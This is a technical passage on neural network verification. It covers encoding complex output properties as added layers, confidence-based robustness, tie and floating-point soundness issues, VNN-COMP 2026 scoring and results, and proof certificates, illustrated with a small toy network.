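1. The "and" signal for class 4 is ReLU(y1 − y4 + 0.005) + ReLU(y2 − y4 + 0.005). The two margins always add up to 0.1, so this signal is at least 0.11.
2. The signal for class 3 has the same form. It is lowest at x2 = −0.4, where it is 0.205.
3. The final output is ReLU(0.02 − signal 3) + ReLU(0.02 − signal 4). Both terms are 0 throughout the box.

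The output never reaches η, so the query "output ≥ 0.01" is unsatisfiable and the property holds.

The number of added neurons grows in proportion to the length of the formula, and the number of added layers is at most the number of alternating levels of "and" and "or" in it. The formula does not have to be in DNF, which avoids the growth in length that DNF causes for some top-k conditions. Bunel and colleagues' encoding also avoids this growth and needs no η, but without max-pooling it needs more layers, because the ReLU version merges only two values at a time.

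#### Which way the encoding can err

By the soundness theorem, if the unsafe set is an "or" at the top level and the verifier proves that the final output stays below η throughout P, the original property holds. If the top level is an "and", the verifier must prove that the output stays above η. The theorem does not cover counterexamples, and a counterexample for the extended network might not violate the original property.

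Suppose the unsafe set is "y2 ≥ y1 and y1 ≤ 1.9" at radius 0.24. This set is unreachable because class 1 leads class 2 by at least 0.02 in this box. With η = 0.1, the signal at the input (0.9, 0.24) is ReLU(0.02 + 0.05) + ReLU(−0.1 + 0.05) = 0.07. This is below η, so the verifier returns SAT, although the logits y1 = 1.8 and y2 = 1.78 are outside the unsafe set. With η = 0.01, the signal never falls below 0.025, so the verifier correctly returns UNSAT.

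For an unsafe set in DNF, Afzal and colleagues prove that a counterexample misses each atom by at most 2η, and they state that a similar result holds for CNF. They recommend making η as small as possible, but no smaller than the solver's numerical precision. Their experiments used η = 10⁻⁴, which limits the error to 0.0002, and they observed no false counterexamples caused by the encoding.

### Conditions on confidence

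Softmax confidence is not linear in the logits, so Afzal and colleagues replace each condition on it with a condition on the predicted class's lead over the runner-up. If class t's logit exceeds the next highest by d, its confidence is at most 100/(1 + e^(−d)) per cent, which it would reach if the remaining classes had no weight. Its confidence is at least 100/(1 + (m − 1)·e^(−d)) per cent, which it reaches if all m − 1 other classes tie for second place.

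#### Relaxed robustness

Relaxed robustness allows the label to change if the network's confidence in the new label is below a threshold τ. A confidence of at least τ requires a lead of at least δ = ln(τ/(100 − τ)). The unsafe set therefore consists of the outputs in which some competitor leads every other class by at least δ. This is the union of the targeted conditions, with δ added to each atom.

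At radius 0.4, where class 2 can win, the toy network is still robust in the relaxed sense for τ = 60%. The required lead δ is then 0.405, but class 2's lead over class 1 never exceeds 0.3, and class 3 never wins.

Because the replacement enlarges the unsafe set, a counterexample may have a confidence below τ. For a classifier with ten classes, the lowest confidence it could have is:

| Threshold τ | Required lead δ | Lowest possible confidence |
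|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 14.3% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 30.8% |
| 95% | 2.94 | 67.9% |

These are worst cases, in which the other nine classes all tie. With 1,000 classes and a threshold of 80%, the actual confidence can be as low as 0.4%, so the user should always compute it for a returned input.

#### Strong robustness

Strong robustness is stricter than ordinary robustness. If the network's confidence on the reference image is at least τ1, the label must stay the same throughout P and its confidence must stay above τ2. In one example from the paper, a small change to an image lowers the confidence in "ship" from 96.17% to 22.21% without changing the label, so the change does not violate ordinary robustness.

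Here the condition can instead be stricter than the threshold requires. Class c must lead every other class by more than ln((m − 1)·τ2/(100 − τ2)), which guarantees a confidence above τ2 even if all the other classes tie. The negation is an "or" of m − 1 atoms, one per competing class, so verifiers that support robustness queries can handle it without extra layers.

The toy network's confidence at (1, 0) is 50.7%. If the confidence in class 1 must stay above 40%, the linear condition requires a lead of ln(4/3), about 0.288. The property holds at every radius below 0.25, but the linear condition proves it only up to about 0.106. At radius 0.2, the verifier returns (1, 0.2) as a counterexample, although the confidence there is 46.5%, still above 40%.

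Afzal and colleagues also define smoothness, which requires the confidence in the original label to stay within a fixed distance of its value on the reference image.

### What the experiments measured

Afzal and colleagues report 8,870 benchmarks on networks ranging from 512 ReLUs to 138 million parameters. The networks and input regions come from VNN-COMP 2021 to 2024. The four datasets supply only 458 pairs of a network and an input region: 90 for MNIST, 305 for CIFAR-10, 45 for German traffic signs and 18 for ImageNet. The total of 8,870 therefore seems to count each pair many times, under different properties and thresholds.

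They compared three set-ups: Marabou with the condition encoded directly as constraints, Marabou with added layers, and α,β-CROWN with added layers. The comparison covers only MNIST because Marabou ran out of memory on many of the larger problems. α,β-CROWN did best, and Marabou did better with added layers than with direct constraints. α,β-CROWN's lead mostly reflects the strength of the verifier. Only the two Marabou runs isolate the effect of the encoding, and they involve three small networks. α,β-CROWN had no interface for entering these conditions directly, so it could not be tested in the same way.

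The results for relaxed robustness vary greatly between datasets. On MNIST, raising the threshold turned counterexamples into proofs, and no timeouts remained at thresholds of 80% and above. On ImageNet, 11 of 18 problems timed out at every threshold. The single counterexample became a timeout at thresholds of 60% and 80% and a proof at 90% and 95%.

The confidence threshold made no difference on the traffic signs. Even with a 98% threshold, the verifier found counterexamples for 42 of the 45 problems and timed out on the other three. In one case, the network classified an 80 km/h sign correctly with 100% confidence, but after a small change to the image it classified the sign as 120 km/h with 99.99% confidence, so the threshold does not prevent such errors.

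The strong-robustness runs also included many vacuous results. The first threshold, τ1, was 57.5%, the average confidence over all reference images. Every MNIST image fell below it, so the property held for all of them without any verification. When Afzal and colleagues lowered τ1 to 22% for MNIST and required confidence to stay above a threshold of at least 17%, all the remaining proofs were vacuous.

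### Reducing a property to robustness

Added layers can also turn a general property into an ordinary robustness problem. *DNNV* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021) describes a tool that does this for verifiers that accept only one kind of property. The tool appends layers that classify each output as a violation or a non-violation. The property holds if the extended network predicts "non-violation" on the whole input region.

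In one example, a classifier of clothing images must not score "pullover" lower than "sneaker" when it classifies an image as a coat. MIPVerify accepts only robustness properties, so it cannot check this condition directly, but it can check the reduced version.

For a single polytope, the sum of ReLUs gives a simple suffix of this kind. The extended network has two outputs, s for "non-violation" and a constant 0 for "violation". The two outputs tie exactly when the original output lies in the polytope, because s is then 0. Otherwise, the "non-violation" output is larger.

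DNNV also translates file formats and simplifies networks, for example by merging batch normalisation, a rescaling step, into the layer before it. Shriver and colleagues tested it with 13 verifiers and 19 sets of benchmarks. Of the 223 pairs of verifier and benchmark set that could in principle work together, 68 (30%) worked without DNNV and 166 (74%) with it. Planet could run on 16 sets instead of 5, and nnenum on 13 instead of 1. These figures count whether a verifier can run on a problem, whether or not it solves it. The increase combines the effects of property reduction, format translation and simplification.

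#### Opening general properties to attacks

Most adversarial attacks look for a change of class, so they cannot search directly for violations of other properties. Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer remove this limit in *Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks*. Their tool, DNNF, reduces a property to a set of robustness problems and runs attacks on them.

*The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) describes DNNF, one of the entrants, as a tool that searches for counterexamples and never proves a property. In the competition, DNNF used its own version of PGD, but it can also run attacks from two public Python libraries. The reduction let it handle conditions that relate outputs to inputs, such as y > x.

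*Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) uses DNNF to search for faults in software-controlled physical systems. The method trains a network on data from the system, then attacks the network. A counterexample is only a candidate until it is tested on the real system, because the network may not model the system accurately.

The form of the added layers affects whether a gradient attack can make progress. To check the toy network's robustness at radius 0.3, a user might choose the output ReLU(y2 − y1) + ReLU(y3 − y1), which is positive exactly when a competitor outscores class 1. This output is 0 wherever x2 is at most 0.25, which is eleven twelfths of the box. An attack that starts there usually has a zero gradient and does not move. The smallest margin, as in Bunel and colleagues' form, has a nonzero gradient almost everywhere, although following it can still lead towards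 the wrong competitor.

The flip has the same problem. With η = 10⁻⁴, the final ReLU is 0 whenever every polytope's signal exceeds 0.0002, so the output is constant over nearly all safe inputs. An attack on this network needs a starting point very close to a violation, or a loss that uses the values before the final ReLU.

#### One merged model

Shriver's newer verifier, Agate, entered VNN-COMP 2026. According to his description in Ladner and colleagues, it transforms the network and the specification much as DNNF does, but combines all the subproblems into a single model whose output indicates whether the query is satisfiable. It then runs an attack in parallel with interval bounds and input splitting.

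Agate ranked last of 13 tools, but this is weak evidence about the merged model. A late bug made Agate return invalid counterexamples, the verifier was an early version, and it used only the simplest form of bound propagation.

### Conditions that involve the input

Some properties compare the output with a value that depends on the input. The LinearizeNN benchmark in VNN-COMP checks whether a neural controller that steers a taxiing aircraft stays close to a simpler linear model. For an input x and an output y, the requirement has the form

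A·x + b + L ≤ y ≤ A·x + b + U

where L and U are the permitted errors. The older VNN-LIB format could not express a condition on both x and y. The benchmark's authors therefore added a skip connection, a link that carries the inputs past the other layers to the output. A further linear layer then computes the quantities that the condition compares.

In the toy network, suppose y1 must stay within 0.15 of 2·x1 on the shifted box around (0.3, 0). The added output is d = y1 − 2·x1, and the unsafe set is "d < −0.15 or d > 0.15". The difference is 0 where both ReLUs are active and at most 0.1 elsewhere, so the property holds. Bounding y1 and 2·x1 separately would not prove it, because both run from 0.2 to 1 over this box, which would allow a difference of up to 0.8.

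#### Non-linear checks

The networks in the ml4acopf benchmark predict how to run an electrical grid at low cost, and the goal is to determine how badly a prediction can violate the grid's physical constraints. Each file contains the predictor followed by added layers that calculate violations of the power balance, line capacity, generator output, and voltage constraints. These calculations are in the network because VNN-LIB did not support trigonometric functions.

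The predictor contains only linear layers and ReLUs, but the second component uses sine, cosine, squares and sigmoids. Fixing the phase of every ReLU no longer gives a linear problem, so a verifier that is complete for ReLU networks is no longer guaranteed to be complete here. It can still prove the property with sound bounds on the curved functions, usually after splitting their input ranges.

#### Networks before the network

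Layers can also go in front of the network, to produce inputs that a box cannot describe. The LinearizeNN controller works from camera images, so its file begins with a generator that turns four numbers into an image. Two of the numbers give the aircraft's sideways position and heading, and the other two represent changes in the surroundings. The verifier then searches a four-dimensional box instead of a box with a dimension for every pixel. The proof covers only the images that the generator can produce.

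The competition's cGAN benchmark places a second trained network at the end. A generator produces an image of the road ahead with a vehicle at a requested distance, and a discriminator estimates the distance from the image. The property requires the estimate to match the requested distance. A proof therefore shows that the two networks are consistent with each other, but the image could still show the wrong distance if the discriminator's estimate is wrong.

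### Auxiliary networks for two runs

Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, use both kinds of addition for properties that compare several runs. Their construction has three parts:

1. An input network turns one box of numbers into a tuple of inputs that the property compares.
2. As in self-composition, copies of the network under test each process one of these inputs.
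3. A checking network takes all the inputs and outputs and returns one number, which is at least 0 exactly when the property holds for that tuple.

Boetius and Leue build the input and checking networks by hand, without training, from linear layers, minimums and maximums, so the networks represent the conditions exactly. For any condition in DNF, the checking network takes the minimum within each "and" and then the maximum over the "or".

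The check that raising x1 never lowers y1 in the toy network uses a box over three numbers, p, q and x2. The input network turns these into the inputs for two runs, (min(p, q), x2) and (max(p, q), x2), and the checking network subtracts the first run's y1 from the second's. On the box of radius 0.2 around (1, 0), the result is 2·(max(p, q) − min(p, q)), which is never negative. Boetius and Leue's own definition of monotonicity lets the other inputs differ between the two runs, which makes the property much stricter than the usual one.

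For global robustness, the box contains an input and a shift. The input network adds the shift and moves the result back into the permitted range if necessary. Fairness with respect to a sensitive attribute needs one copy of the network for each value of the attribute, so the problem grows with the number of values.

VNN-LIB 2.0 can now express such properties without a merged file, but the method still suits verifiers that accept only one network and a simple output condition. The verifier must support networks with branching connections. Boetius and Leue suggest α,β-CROWN for this reason, but they did no experiments.

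### What the extra layers cost

The added ReLUs can be unstable even when no ReLU in the original network is. At radius 0.2 around (1, 0), both ReLUs of the toy network are always active. The smaller margin is

(y1 − y2) − ReLU((y1 − y2) − (y1 − y3))

and the input to the new ReLU is −0.5 − 4·x2, which ranges from −1.3 to 0.3. A split on this ReLU decides which class is the closer competitor.

The new ReLUs can also loosen the bounds. The first margin lies between 0.1 and 0.9, and the new ReLU's output between 0 and 0.3, so interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2 for the smaller margin. Applied to the two margins separately, it would give the exact minimum of 0.1. Linear bound propagation with the triangle relaxation also gives 0.1 in this small example, but errors can accumulate with more classes and layers.

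The CIFAR-10 results of Afzal and colleagues suggest how large the total cost can be. They checked ordinary robustness and three related properties on the same 305 problems:

| Property | Violated | Proved | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary robustness | 14.43% | 72.13% | 13.44% |
| Top-2 robustness | 13.48% | 45.20% | 41.32% |
| Relaxed top-2 robustness | 9.18% | 51.48% | 39.34% |
| Top-2 with permitted confusions | 9.51% | 53.11% | 37.38% |

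Relaxed top-2 robustness requires either the highest-scoring label or the set of the two highest to stay the same, so any network that is robust in the ordinary sense on a region also satisfies it. At least 72.13% of the problems must have this property, but the verifier proved it for only 51.48%. On at least 63 problems, the weaker property was true but harder to prove than ordinary robustness. The last property in the table is also weaker than ordinary robustness and shows a similar gap.

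Afzal and colleagues attribute the extra timeouts to the "and" of "or"s in these conditions. α,β-CROWN could check the conditions only through the added layers, so the data cannot separate the effect of the layers from that of the "and" of "or"s. A user can avoid many of the extra timeouts by running the ordinary robustness query first and trying the weaker property only if that fails.

Finally, the verifier no longer checks the same network that the deployed system runs. A false counterexample is easy to catch by running the network on it, as DNNV does before reporting any counterexample, but a false proof provides no input to test. If someone reverses a sign in the added layers, the verifier may correctly prove a statement about the extended network that is unrelated to the property.

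One safeguard is to run the original and extended files on many ordinary inputs and check that the extended file's result matches the original condition evaluated on the original outputs. The sample needs to include inputs that violate the condition, if necessary from outside P, because a file whose last layer always outputs "safe" would pass a test on safe inputs alone. Comparing the weights of the original layers in the two files also shows whether the conversion changed them.

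## Ties, rounding and how far an answer can be trusted

When two scores tie, the verdict can depend on whether the query uses ≥ or >. If class 1 must score strictly higher than class 3, the negation is y3 ≥ y1, so a tie counts as a violation. If a tie is acceptable, the property is y1 ≥ y3 and its negation is y3 > y1. On the toy network's box of radius 0.5 around (1, 0), the margin y1 − y3 = 1 + 2·x2 is 0 along the edge x2 = −0.5 and positive everywhere else. The class 3 query is therefore satisfiable with ≥, for example at (1, −0.5), where the logits are (2, 0.5, 2), and unsatisfiable with >. The verdict of the full robustness query depends on the same choice at radius 0.25, where class 2 ties with class 1.

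The right choice between ≥ and > depends on the program that reads the logits. Many argmax routines return the lowest-numbered of the tied classes. If classes 1 and 3 tie, such a routine returns class 1, which is harmless if class 1 is correct and an error if class 3 is. The exact negation for a correct class c then uses y_t ≥ y_c for each competitor t numbered below c and y_t > y_c for each competitor numbered above it. VNN-LIB has both symbols, so an author can write this condition.

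Ties usually fill only thin slices of the input region, but they can be more widespread. If the output layer has no biases, every logit is 0 wherever all the ReLUs in the last hidden layer are inactive, so all the classes tie across that whole region. Networks that compute in 8-bit integers have at most 256 possible values for each logit, so their logits often tie. Added layers can also create ties by design. With the two-output suffix for a single polytope, the "violation" output can equal the "non-violation" output but never exceed it. A query that requires "violation" to be strictly larger is therefore never satisfiable, and the verifier would appear to prove every property.

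### Strict inequalities in a linear solver

A linear programming solver accepts only ≤, ≥ and =. Over a bounded region that includes its edges, a linear expression always reaches a largest value, and the solver finds it at a corner. A strict inequality excludes an edge, so the expression may have no largest value.

It is safer to write ≥ anyway and treat ties as unsafe. An UNSAT answer then proves the property however the program breaks ties, but the solver may also raise false alarms. Suppose again that y1 must lie between 1.5 and 2.5, now on the box of radius 0.25. Since y1 = 2·x1 ranges from exactly 1.5 to exactly 2.5, the property holds, and its exact negation, "y1 < 1.5 or y1 > 2.5", is unsatisfiable. With ≤ and ≥, the solver can return (1.25, 0), where y1 = 2.5 is an acceptable output. Checking that input against the original condition shows that the alarm is false, but the user still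 has no proof.

The other remedy is to add a small margin δ, replacing y3 > y1 with y3 ≥ y1 + δ. This excludes ties, but it also excludes every violation smaller than δ, so it can produce a false proof. With δ = 0.01, the class 3 query is unsatisfiable at every radius below 0.505. But at radius 0.504, the input (1, −0.504) gives the logits (2, 0.492, 2.008), so class 3 wins by 0.008.

In exact arithmetic, a solver can avoid both errors by maximising y3 − y1 over the region and comparing the result with 0. At radius 0.5 the maximum is exactly 0, so class 3 can tie with class 1 but never beat it. With several strict inequalities, the solver adds a variable t, requires every inequality to hold by a margin of at least t, and checks whether the largest possible t is positive. This works only if the solver can distinguish 0 from a very small positive number. Most linear programming solvers use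 floating point and accept constraints violated by about a millionth, so they cannot reliably separate > from ≥ when the margin is smaller than that.

### Real numbers and machine numbers

A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant decimal digits, and the computer rounds the result of every operation to fit. The effect is easier to follow on an imaginary machine that keeps three digits. Here it runs the toy network on two inputs:

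| | (1, 0.246) | (1, 0.254) |
|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 | 1.246, rounded to 1.25 | 1.254, rounded to 1.25 |
| x1 − x2 | 0.754 | 0.746 |
| y1 | 2.004, rounded to 2.00 | 1.996, rounded to 2.00 |
| y2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Exact y1 − y2 | 0.008 | −0.008 |

At radius 0.246, a verifier correctly proves for real numbers that class 1 scores strictly higher than class 2, but the machine computes a tie at (1, 0.246), which violates that property. At radius 0.254, the input (1, 0.254) is a real counterexample because class 2 leads by 0.008, but the machine again computes a tie, and a program that breaks ties by picking the lowest-numbered class outputs class 1. So a proof and a counterexample that are both correct for real numbers can fail on the machine. With 32-bit numbers, this happens at differences of roughly 10⁻⁷, and errors can add up over the many operations of a deep network.

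The order of operations also affects the result. On the three-digit machine, 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 gives 1.00 from left to right, since each addition rounds back down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 1.01. Two programs that run the same network file can therefore produce different logits if they add the terms of a sum in different orders, as a graphics processor and a CPU may.

A verifier usually computes in floating point as well, so its bounds contain rounding errors. If it calculates a lower bound of 0.00000001 for a margin, the true minimum may be slightly negative.

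#### Demonstrations that verifiers could be fooled

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point errors cause wrong verdicts in practice. For a pretrained network, they gave an efficient method for finding inputs on which a complete verifier's robustness claims were false. They also designed a network's architecture and weights so that an incomplete verifier returned wrong results. They concluded that a verifier must accurately or conservatively model every floating-point computation in both the network and the verifier.

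Zombori and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built networks whose actual robustness differed radically from what a complete verifier calculated. They also inserted a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes the prediction) that the verifier missed.

Rounding errors can be large enough to change a verdict even when the output is not near the boundary. Suppose a network computes (x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000. For x = 1, the result is 1 in real numbers and in 64-bit arithmetic. But 32-bit numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so adding 1 changes nothing and the result is 0. A verifier that computes in 64 bits would therefore get the 32-bit network's output wrong by 1. Ordinary training rarely produces such weights, so the danger is greatest when the person who supplies the network wants to deceive the verifier.

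#### What verifiers do about it now

A verifier can guard against its own rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, which is called outward rounding. On the three-digit machine, the sum 1.246 becomes the interval from 1.24 to 1.25, which contains the exact value. PyRAT is the only entrant in VNN-COMP 2026 whose description includes a claim of floating-point soundness. The claim has no restriction in the 2025 report by Kaulen and colleagues, but the 2026 description in Ladner and colleagues limits it to runs on a CPU, and PyRAT competed that year on a machine with a GPU.

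Bounds that contain the exact real-number output may still miss the output of the deployed program. Linear bound propagation proves the toy network's margin over class 2 by cancelling x1, which leaves 0.5 − 2·x2. The deployed program computes y1 and y2 separately, without this cancellation, and rounds at each step. To cover the program, the verifier must add an allowance for every rounding, and the allowance depends on the order in which the program adds. *No Soundness in the Real World* argues on these grounds that a verifier can be sound for the real-number network and still wrong about the deployed one.

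The numeric types in VNN-LIB 2.0 let users choose between real and floating-point arithmetic, but a verifier still needs a method for the one they choose. ONNX also lacks a formal semantics, so there is no official definition of what a network file computes. A working group began defining a semantics for a safety-related subset of ONNX in 2024, but Roy and colleagues report that it had not announced a release date as of 2026.

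A user can guard against small errors by enlarging the unsafe set, for example from y2 ≥ y1 to y2 ≥ y1 − δ. An UNSAT answer then proves that class 1 leads by more than δ, so the deployed network also chooses class 1 if its rounding errors change the margin by less than δ. At radius 0.2 the toy network's smallest margin is 0.1, about 400,000 times the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers at the size of these logits, so a few rounding errors cannot eliminate it. For a large network, the user can estimate the errors by comparing 32-bit and 64-bit outputs on many inputs, though this does not guarantee an upper limit.

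### How VNN-COMP checks a counterexample

Because computers round their calculations, the competition has to decide what counts as a violation. Kaulen and colleagues report that some tools' counterexample files omitted the network's output or gave one that differed from the organisers' calculation. The organisers therefore discarded the tools' outputs and recomputed them from the inputs with ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running ONNX files.

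Editions before 2026 also accepted a counterexample that broke the specification's constraints by no more than a fixed tolerance, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. Suppose the property is that class 1 scores higher than class 2 on the box of radius 0.24998, and the tolerance is 10⁻⁴. Class 1's smallest margin in the box is 0.00004, so UNSAT is the right answer. But the organisers would also accept (1, 0.25005) as a counterexample, because class 2 wins there by 0.0001 and the point is only 0.00007 outside the box. The tolerance in effect enlarges the box slightly, and SAT is the right answer for the larger box.

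For 2026 the organisers removed the tolerance on inputs. They ran each submitted input in a fixed environment, with ONNX Runtime 1.26.0, ONNX 1.21.0 and Python 3.12, on the CPU of the machine type that the tool's developers had chosen. They then compared the resulting output with the original output constraints and sorted the counterexamples into three groups:

- A counterexample is correct if the input and the recomputed output both meet the specification exactly.
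- It is correct with tolerance if the input meets the specification exactly but the output meets it only to within 10⁻⁴.
- Otherwise it is incorrect and costs 150 points.

The toy network gives an example of each case, using the single unsafe condition y2 ≥ y1:

| Radius | Returned input | y2 − y1 | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | (1, 0.29) | 0.08 | correct |
| 0.24998 | (1, 0.24998) | −0.00004 | correct with tolerance |
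| 0.24998 | (1, 0.25005) | 0.0001 | incorrect, because the input is outside the box |
| 0.24998 | (1, 0.2499) | −0.0002 | incorrect, because the output misses by too much |

Ladner and colleagues write that only exact counterexamples receive the regular score for a SAT result, but they also write that counterexamples in the second group received full points. If the second statement is right, contradictory answers can still both earn points. In the second row, for example, class 1 is ahead and the property is true, yet the tool that returned the input would score as much as the one that proved the property. Unlike in earlier years, a counterexample in the second group does not establish that the instance is SAT, so another tool cannot lose 150 points for reporting UNSAT because of it.

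The organisers kept the output tolerance because a mathematically valid counterexample near the boundary may produce slightly different outputs in ONNX Runtime than in the tool that found it. Without the tolerance, the tool would lose 150 points over a rounding difference.

Checking inputs without tolerance can reject points meant to lie on the edge of the box. For example, 0.3 has no exact 32-bit form, and the nearest 32-bit number is about 0.300000012. If the upper bound is 0.3 and the check compares the stored number with the decimal bound, it rejects the input. Attacks such as PGD often finish on the edge, but a tool can avoid the problem by returning a point slightly inside the box, as in the first row of the table.

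Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. The reference output is rounded, so a counterexample very close to the boundary may be valid in one environment and invalid in another. Using the same software each time makes the classification repeatable, but doesn't establish whether the counterexample is valid for a network that runs in a different environment.

### Benchmarks with a known answer

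A valid counterexample settles an instance, but nothing in the competition directly checks an UNSAT answer. A tool loses points for a false proof only if another tool finds a violation. In the vision transformer benchmark of VNN-COMP 2026, ACT proved all 200 instances, while the next best tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 123. The benchmark's proposers had removed most of the instances with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT's result may be genuine, but the absence of penalties is only weak evidence that it is.

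SobolBox reports UNSAT based on sampling, which can miss violations. On LinearizeNN it answered all 60 instances without a penalty, as several sound tools did. On the cGAN benchmark it answered all 21 but received two penalties. It found ten violations there and the best tools found twelve, so the penalties probably came from two violations that its samples missed.

#### SAT ReLU

The SAT ReLU benchmark, the source of the two-atom polytope example above, encodes logical formulas as networks and has a known answer for every instance. It uses 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable generated formulas, with between 2 and 100 variables and up to five clauses per variable. Each network has one hidden layer, with one ReLU per clause and two per variable.

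α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright solved all 100 instances. NNV and n2v found a counterexample for each satisfiable formula but proved none of the unsatisfiable ones. CORA proved all 50 unsatisfiable instances, found 49 counterexamples and received one penalty. The penalty must be for the remaining satisfiable formula, for which CORA either claimed a false proof or returned an invalid counterexample.

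SuperSimple received 14 penalties and a negative score, although it solved 65 instances, so even a minimal verifier can give wrong answers.

#### SoundnessBench

In SoundnessBench, some of the specifications contain counterexamples that its designers deliberately made hard for attacks such as PGD to find. A verifier that wrongly reports UNSAT on such an instance contradicts a violation that is known to exist. The designers are the α,β-CROWN team, who also compete. The benchmark has 60 instances on two networks, one plain and one with skip connections, and both use only common operations so that most tools can run them. The 2026 results were:

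| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |

There are at least 45 violations, and SuperSimple's attack found none of them, so the designers succeeded in hiding them from a standard attack. CORA also found none, but it made no false claims about them, as a sound verifier should when it fails. α,β-CROWN answered every instance, but a single penalty left it with 440 points against Vibecheck's 530.

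NeuralSAT's eight penalties are the most worrying result in the table, but it is unclear how many were for false proofs, because Ladner and colleagues count incorrect results and missing counterexamples together. The same is true of the 1,135 penalties in the regular track. Agate, which had a counterexample bug, received 955 of them. NeuralSAT and nnenum together received 140 of the other 180 on safeNLP, a benchmark of sentence classifiers.

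Five tools received no penalties in the regular track: Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, n2v and Bright. Vibecheck's result is notable because its developers wrote it over two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, and it came second overall. Having no penalties is only indirect evidence that a tool's answers are correct, since it shows that no other tool refuted them.

ACT includes a test for bugs that takes less computation. It runs the network on sample inputs and checks that each neuron's value lies within the bounds the verifier computed. On the toy network at radius 0.2, for example, h1 should lie between 0.6 and 1.4. If a bug produced an upper limit of 1.1, the sample (1, 0.2), where h1 = 1.2, would expose it. Passing this test does not prove that the verifier has no bugs.

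### Proof certificates

A proof certificate lets a small, separate program check an UNSAT answer without repeating the search. For a problem with only linear inequalities, the certificate can be a list of non-negative weights, as in Farkas's lemma. Take the query y2 ≥ y1 on the shifted box of radius 0.2 around (0.3, 0), where both ReLUs are unstable. These inequalities and weights form a certificate:

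| Inequality | Source | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| h1 − h2 ≥ 0.5 | the unsafe condition y2 ≥ y1 | 1 |
| h1 ≤ 0.875·(x1 + x2 + 0.1) | triangle relaxation of the first ReLU | 1 |
| h2 ≥ x1 − x2 | second ReLU | 0.875 |
| h2 ≥ 0 | second ReLU | 0.125 |
| x2 ≤ 0.2 | input box | 1.75 |

The checker multiplies each inequality by its weight and adds the results. The variables cancel, leaving 0.5 ≤ 0.4375. This is false, so no input in the box satisfies the query. The checker also has to confirm that each inequality is valid, including the range from −0.1 to 0.7 for x1 + x2 on which the triangle depends. It can do all this in fractions, without rounding. A verifier may find the weights with fast, inexact arithmetic, because wrong weights cannot make the checker accept a false statement, though they can make the check fail.

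If the verifier has to split on ReLUs, the certificate becomes a tree. Each leaf needs its own weights, and the checker must confirm that the branches cover every case. Marabou produces proof trees for its UNSAT answers. According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, the size of such a tree depends heavily on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, so the proof may take a lot of memory to store even for small networks. Producing proofs also slows the search, because the verifier must turn off any optimisation that the proof format does not support.

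#### Proofs through a smaller network

The same paper, by Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), proposes shortening proofs by replacing the network with a simplified, abstract one. The certificate combines a proof that the property holds for the abstract network with a proof that the abstract network over-approximates the original, so that an UNSAT answer carries over to the original.

The abstraction comes from CORA, which removes neurons and replaces their contribution to the next layer with an interval. Suppose the last layer of the toy network computes the margin over class 3, which is h1 − h2 + 1. At radius 0.2, h2 lies between 0.6 and 1.4, so CORA can delete h2 and write the margin as h1 plus a number between −0.4 and 0.4. Since h1 is at least 0.6, the margin is at least 0.2, and the network with one ReLU is enough to prove the property. The second part of the certificate only has to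 establish the range of h2.

The same deletion loses too much precision to verify class 2, whose margin is 0.5 − h1 + h2. Replacing h2 with its interval gives a lower bound of −0.3 on the margin. The abstract query is satisfiable at (1.2, 0.2) with h2 = 0.6, but the original network gives h2 = 1 and a margin of 0.1 at that input, so the counterexample is not real. The method then restores some of the deleted neurons and repeats the query.

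To save time, the proposed algorithm first checks each abstract network without producing a proof, so it can use any fast verifier. It builds the two parts of the certificate only after an UNSAT answer, and refines the network further if either part fails.

Elboher and colleagues present this as work in progress. They describe how Marabou and CORA would work together but leave a full implementation and evaluation for later, so they expect much smaller proofs but have not measured them. They also have to convert the abstract network before Marabou can check it, because its constants are intervals. If a large network stays provable only when the abstraction error is small, the abstraction may remove few neurons and save little.

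The VNN-COMP organisers would eventually like to require a certificate for every UNSAT answer. For benchmarks with known answers, they plan to explore using those answers as the ground truth in scoring. Neither change would remove the difference between the network as a function on real numbers and the program that runs it. A certificate that treats the network's arithmetic as exact remains valid even when rounding makes the deployed program output a different class.
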